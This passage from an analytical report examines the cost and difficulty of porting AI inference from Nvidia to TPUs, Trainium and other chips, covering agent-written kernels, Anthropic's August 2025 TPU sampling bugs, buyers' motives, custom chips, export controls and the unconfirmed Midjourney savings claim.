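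The last gains also depend on knowledge of the chip, and the chip's maker holds most of it. Because Meta designed MTIA, it could give its agents a library of facts about the chip, including details that no public model had seen in training. A firm that rents a competitor's accelerator gets only what the maker publishes. Chip makers are therefore better placed than their customers to use agents for porting, and a maker that wants to win customers from Nvidia has a strong incentive to do so.

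In *AVO* (March 2026), Chen, Ye and colleagues at Nvidia set a coding agent to improve the attention kernel on the B200. The agent could read Nvidia's manuals and the source code of FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source attention kernel. It worked for seven days without human help, tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the one in Nvidia's own library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, both of which had taken experts months. On some settings with short prompts, the difference was too small to measure. The agent then adapted the kernel to a related form of attention in about 30 minutes.

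This only slightly weakens the hope that agents will close the speed gap. A week of work on Nvidia's best-tuned kernel gained a few percent. A challenger whose kernels run far below its hardware's limit has much more to gain from the same week, as PyTorch's more than fourfold gain on a TPU attention kernel suggests. If both sides use agents equally well, the challenger should catch up on standard operations, but Nvidia would keep an advantage on new ones because researchers usually write those for its chips first.

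### From a fast kernel to a working model

A kernel that does well in a test can still fail inside a real model. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 384 tasks built from 47 real models. It compared the AI agents' kernels with those already used in production systems such as vLLM, a far harder baseline than plain PyTorch. Five AI systems used 6,900 agent-hours and 42 billion tokens on a subset of 11 models, running on Nvidia's B200.

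When tested one at a time, the kernels from four of the five systems were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the production kernels. But when Oliaro and colleagues put each system's winning kernels into the models unchanged, only 22 of 110 combinations ran correctly. Many of the others crashed on matrix sizes that the kernel tests had not included, or were incompatible with PyTorch's compiler. Some passed every kernel test but still ruined the model's output. For example, one image generator produced only textures.

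With the faulty kernels removed, the best system made whole models 1.25 times as fast on average, and language models ran within 6% of their speed with the production kernels. Much of the gap between kernel speedups and whole-model speedups arises because each kernel accounts for only part of the running time. A 6.6-fold speedup on 20% of a model's running time makes the whole model only 1.2 times as fast.

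The ranking of the agents also changed. Claude Code equalled or beat a system called KDA on isolated kernels, but its kernels worked in 6 of the 11 models, while KDA's worked in all 11. KDA uses the same Claude model but adds steps for planning and review, which suggests that when a firm ports a service, much of the reliability comes from how it organises the checking.

The 6% figure applies to a chip whose kernels experts had already tuned, so it probably understates what agents could do on a newer architecture. But none of these tests moves a complete serving system to another maker's chip and runs it under live traffic, with prefill and decode on separate chips and conversations of every length. They also end once the code works, while the production software keeps changing. Oliaro and colleagues found that the software's speed on the median model shifted by 1% to 9% in four months, so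 a port that matches it at launch may not match it by the next release.

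## Case reports: firms that changed chips or run several kinds

Anthropic is the best-documented example of a firm that runs one family of models on chips from several makers. It serves Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and has published a detailed account of how one of these stacks failed.

### Why Anthropic uses three kinds of chip

In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic says it uses three kinds of chip to get the capacity and geographic spread to serve users worldwide. It does not mention price. Peake reports that Claude runs on over a million Trainium chips. SemiAnalysis wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic had committed to more than a million TPUs, about 400,000 of them bought and 600,000 rented through Google's cloud. Anthropic uses the TPUs mainly for training, so only part of any saving applies to serving.

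Anthropic wants users to get equally good answers whichever chip handles their request, so its engineers have to check any infrastructure change on every platform and in every configuration. The company has not said what this work costs, but the wages are probably a minor expense. A hundred engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, or about 1% of the roughly $4.8 billion a year that Anthropic seems to spend on serving. The cost of mistakes that reach users is harder to estimate.

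### Three faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults, which overlapped in time.

| Fault | Began | Ended | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for million-token conversations | August 5 | Fix released September 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
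| A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted the choice of tokens | August 25 | September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share of requests not published |
| A change to the sampling code triggered a bug in Google's XLA compiler | August 25–26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

Anthropic does not link the routing fault to any kind of chip. That fault affected the most people, sending at least one message to the wrong servers for about 30% of Claude Code users. The other two faults occurred only on TPUs. The wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

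The compiler fault arose in sampling, the step at the end of decode in which the software picks the next token. The model gives every token a probability. The sampling code ranks the tokens by probability, keeps adding tokens from the top until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 99%, and picks one of them at random. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across tens of chips, which have to rank them together.

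Claude's models compute these probabilities in a 16-bit format, while the TPU's vector unit is built for 32-bit numbers. By default, XLA may convert some operations to 32 bits because they run faster that way, and leave others in 16. The two formats round differently. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010, the 16-bit format stores it as 0.4004, because in that range it can hold only multiples of about 0.002. If one operation then finds the highest probability in 32 bits and another looks for tokens that reach it in 16 bits, no token qualifies, and the most probable one is dropped.

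Anthropic's engineers first saw this in December 2024, when the TPU version of Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token at a setting that should always choose it. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mixture of formats and rewrote the sampling code to fix it. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

The workaround had been hiding a second bug. The code used approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens but can make mistakes among the least probable ones. On TPUs it sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on a CPU. The bug was hard to reproduce because its appearance depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

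Anthropic switched to an exact version of the operation, which was no longer as slow as it had been, and moved some other steps to 32-bit precision. It accepted a small loss of efficiency and worked with Google's compiler team on a fix.

A firm that used only TPUs could have hit the same compiler bug, so part of the bug's cost comes from using TPUs at all. Running three stacks made the faults harder to diagnose, because each one produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and the complaints looked random. Anthropic's benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. The company has since written more sensitive tests and said it would run quality checks continuously on live systems. The cost of such checks should be counted in the yearly upkeep of a second stack. Anthropic has not published how much of its engineers' time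 the faults took or how many customers it lost because of them.

### The buyers who followed

In April 2026 Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend", and that it accounted for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. He explained that Anthropic used Google's and Amazon's chips in return for their huge early investments in the company. He said Nvidia had not been ready to invest billions in an AI lab at the time, and called his failure to see the need "my miss".

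In November 2025 Nvidia's shares fell more than 2.5% on a report that Meta was considering moving part of its AI work to TPUs. Nvidia replied on X that it was "a generation ahead", according to Fortune's *Nvidia* (2025). TPUs now run in Meta's own data centres, no more than about a year after that report. Neither the price nor the amount of porting work is public.

It is less clear whether OpenAI moved to TPUs. AleksandarK reported in *NVIDIA's Dominance Challenged as Largest AI Lab Adopts Google TPUs* that OpenAI began renting them in June 2025 for ChatGPT's growing inference load. But OpenAI said at the time that it had no current plans to use TPUs, as Michael Parekh (2026) recalls in *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*. Five months later, SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had not yet deployed any. Most likely, OpenAI ran tests and the press mistook them for a migration.

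By October 2026 the plan was more concrete. Parekh cites a report that OpenAI intends to buy TPUs on undisclosed terms, and an OpenAI job advertisement for an engineer to lead work on optimising its most advanced models for TPUs, for both training and inference. OpenAI therefore seems to expect its own staff to do much of the tuning, and it was still hiring for that work.

Oracle announced in the same week that its cloud would rent out Google's TPU 8t and 8i from 2027. Parekh says it is the first major cloud outside Google to do so. Oracle will buy the chips for large, unnamed customers that it shares with Google. These customers will still have to port their models, but they can then run them on TPUs without moving to Google's cloud. Oracle's and Meta's purchases show that Google no longer has to operate all its TPUs itself. Huang had argued in the April interview that companies which build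 their own chips must also operate them, because the chips were never designed for anyone else to run.

Huang may have been roughly right about volume in April, since Anthropic's orders were far larger than any other outside customer's known orders. But his remark held as a forecast for about six months. His point about finance holds up better, though it does not explain why OpenAI sought TPUs despite Nvidia's financial support. Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI and, in August 2026, agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio built entirely on Nvidia's chips.

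### Price, scarcity or bargaining

A lower price is the obvious motive. The Decoder, summarising a SemiAnalysis cost model, reports that an outside customer such as Anthropic could pay 30% to 50% less per unit of useful computing on TPUs than on Nvidia's systems. That estimate dates from 2025, and the later benchmarks showed smaller gaps in many settings. Price alone also doesn't explain why Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, much of it apparently on Nvidia's chips.

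Scarcity explains those purchases better, and it matches the reason Anthropic gives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called dividing up GPUs inside the company "pain and suffering". Fortune (2026) found that GPUs were scarce even for Nvidia's own research teams. The Information, a technology news site, reports that developers generally prefer Nvidia's chips but take whatever capacity they can get.

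Nvidia's way of rationing chips strengthens this motive. Huang told Patel that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder. Customers get chips roughly in the order they place firm orders, though Nvidia may serve someone else first if a customer's data centre isn't ready. So a lab whose demand suddenly doubles cannot pay Nvidia extra to get chips sooner. It can rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company at the market price, as Anthropic did, or use another maker's chips.

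Bargaining is the hardest motive to document, because discounts are secret. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before using any TPUs, because Nvidia knew OpenAI could switch suppliers. A new deal between Nvidia and OpenAI followed the reports of TPU rentals in 2025, which is consistent with the estimate. But the estimate depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have paid, which no outsider knows. It also seems to conflict with Huang's claim that Nvidia sets a price and sticks to it. Both could be true if OpenAI received its discount as investment money instead of a lower price.

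For a buyer as large as OpenAI, even a small discount would cover the cost of a port. According to Parekh, Huang wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia's servers through 2030. A 1 per cent discount on that would save $6 billion, or 600 times the $10 million port in the earlier break-even example.

The evidence is strongest for scarcity as Anthropic's motive and for bargaining as OpenAI's in 2025. Meta has not given a reason that would settle what its motive was. Oracle is a reseller, so its decision mostly reflects customer demand.

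### Firms that design their own chips

A large AI firm can also reduce its dependence on Nvidia by designing its own chip, as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have done. OpenAI has designed one with Broadcom, and Parekh wrote in October that it was due to enter service by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues list an OpenAI chip called Jalapeño among those already on InferenceX.

Anthropic is at an earlier stage. It is using Claude to help design its own AI chips and has told investors about Claude's skill at chip design, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. The Information has also reported talks between Anthropic and Samsung about manufacturing a chip.

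One reason for a firm to have its own chip is that it can change the driver on its own schedule. Shan and colleagues relay a complaint from PyTorch's maintainers and Nvidia's customers that a simple driver feature spent three months in Nvidia's legal review. But the firm also has to write and maintain everything that Nvidia would otherwise supply, and it may end up with a worse product. Huang pointed to the number of custom chips that companies have cancelled, although he named none.

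Google is reportedly going further than the other firms by planning a server chip with part of Gemini's architecture etched into the silicon (James, 2026, *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*). Google's engineers project that it will produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per watt as the latest TPUs. An earlier version of the project would have fixed Gemini's weights in the chip too, so each new version of the model would have needed new hardware.

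Frozen v2 takes co-design close to its limit and gives up portability to do so. If Google changes Gemini's design, the chips could lose much of their value. By the earlier calculation for a $500,000 server, a chip that became obsolete after one year instead of five would need to produce about four times as many tokens as a general one at the same price. The projected gain would be enough if it applied to tokens per dollar, but Google's engineers measured it per watt, and electricity is a small part of the cost of a chip. The gain matters most where Google cannot get more power for a site.

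### Moves under export controls

Chinese developers may have to port their models even when the new chip is slower and saves no money, because US rules restrict their access to Nvidia's best chips.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but the two companies could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept working with Huawei on inference. The problems contributed to delaying the model's launch, which DeepSeek had planned for May. The cost of the failed attempt is not known.

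Inference was easier to port than training. Training has to keep thousands of chips running together for weeks, so a single unstable part can halt the whole job, while a serving system can restart one group of chips as the others keep running. Dylan Patel says DeepSeek designed V4 for both Blackwell and Huawei's chip, which would go beyond porting. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much speed V4 lost on each chip by being designed to run well on both.

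Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, may face a more sudden change. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in such data centres outside China. If Moonshot can no longer rent them at all, it expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

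The estimate implies at least six extra months for each major model. It combines porting time with the effect of having fewer and weaker chips, so it does not measure porting alone. It is also a forecast by people who may want the rule relaxed. Moving to TPUs or Trainium may not help Moonshot, because the rule covers advanced AI chips, not only Nvidia's.

### The claim that Midjourney cut its bill by 65%

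Articles about leaving Nvidia often cite Midjourney, which sells an AI image generator. Introl's *Google TPU vs NVIDIA GPU* (2025) gives the usual version, in which Midjourney moved its inference from Nvidia clusters to Google's TPU v6e and its monthly bill fell from $2.1 million to under $700,000. That is a cut of about 67% (Introl says 65%), or $16.8 million a year.

Introl, which installs AI hardware for customers, cites only an article on a site called AI News Hub, with no statement from Midjourney or Google. Introl took another example from the same article, an unnamed computer-vision start-up that sold 128 H100s and cut its monthly bill from $340,000 to $89,000. The $340,000 bill works out to about $3.64 per chip-hour, which is high for a firm that owned its chips and nearly twice the hourly cost per chip over five years in the $500,000 server example.

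The claim has also grown as it spread. AI Tech Connect describes reports that apply the 65% figure to Midjourney, Anthropic and Meta together, but warns that none of the three has disclosed such a figure and that nobody has published an audited comparison. Midjourney is under little pressure to publish either, because it is a private company that has avoided venture capital (McEvoy, *Midjourney Is Profitable and Chasing Hardware Dreams. But Can It Survive Google?*).

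The evidence is better for an earlier period. In March 2023, Google Cloud (2023) announced that Midjourney had trained the fourth version of its model on TPUs and was generating customers' images on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, described the same split in a statement that Converge Digest (2023) reprinted, and added that the training code used JAX.

A later move to TPUs and a large saving are both plausible. Introl lists a TPU v6e at 918 trillion operations per second and a discounted price of $0.39 an hour, and an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second. If an H100 rents for $2.49 an hour, the same amount of rated arithmetic costs 66% less on the TPU. This closely matches the claimed saving but does not confirm it, because anyone could have calculated the figure from price lists without seeing Midjourney's bill. The comparison is also crude, since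 the TPU rating is for 16-bit numbers and the H100 rating is for 8-bit ones.

Even if the saving is real, other firms are unlikely to match it. Midjourney already had JAX code and years of experience with TPUs, so it could skip much of the work that a company with PyTorch and CUDA code would face. Image generation also suits a TPU's large multiplier grid, because the model refines the whole picture at once over many steps and its speed depends mostly on arithmetic.

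### What the announcements leave out

Very few of these firms have published the figures that a buyer would need for a break-even calculation.

| Case | Time taken | Money spent or saved | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on three kinds of chip | Years | Not published | Its own engineers, with Google's on the compiler bug |
| Meta on TPUs | About a year at most from the first report | Not known | Not known |
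| OpenAI on TPUs | Over a year from first tests to a plan to buy | Terms not known; outside estimate of a 30% saving on Nvidia chips | OpenAI is hiring engineers for it |
| Oracle renting out TPUs | Due to start in 2027 | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI's own chip | Due in service by the end of 2026 | Not known | OpenAI and Broadcom |
| DeepSeek training on Ascend | Abandoned after some months | Not known | DeepSeek and Huawei |
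| Moonshot without Nvidia chips | At least six more months per major release, by its own forecast | Not known | Not known |
| Midjourney's inference on TPUs | Not known | Claimed saving of $1.4 million a month, unconfirmed | Not known |

Published cases also over-represent successes. Suppose ten firms port their models to a new chip. Five cut their bills by 30%, while the other five find that their bills rise by 10% and go back to the old chip. The average saving is 10%, but if only the first five announce their results, the average published saving is 30%.

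Chip sellers add to the imbalance because they write many of the announcements. Google had good reason to publicise Midjourney in 2023, but would have none to publicise a customer's return to Nvidia. Firms that test a rival chip and decide against it may also prefer to keep quiet, because they can bargain better with their current supplier if it does not know the test went badly.

The failures that became public came out under pressure or by accident. Unnamed people told the Financial Times about DeepSeek's training run, and Anthropic published its report after users had complained for more than a month.
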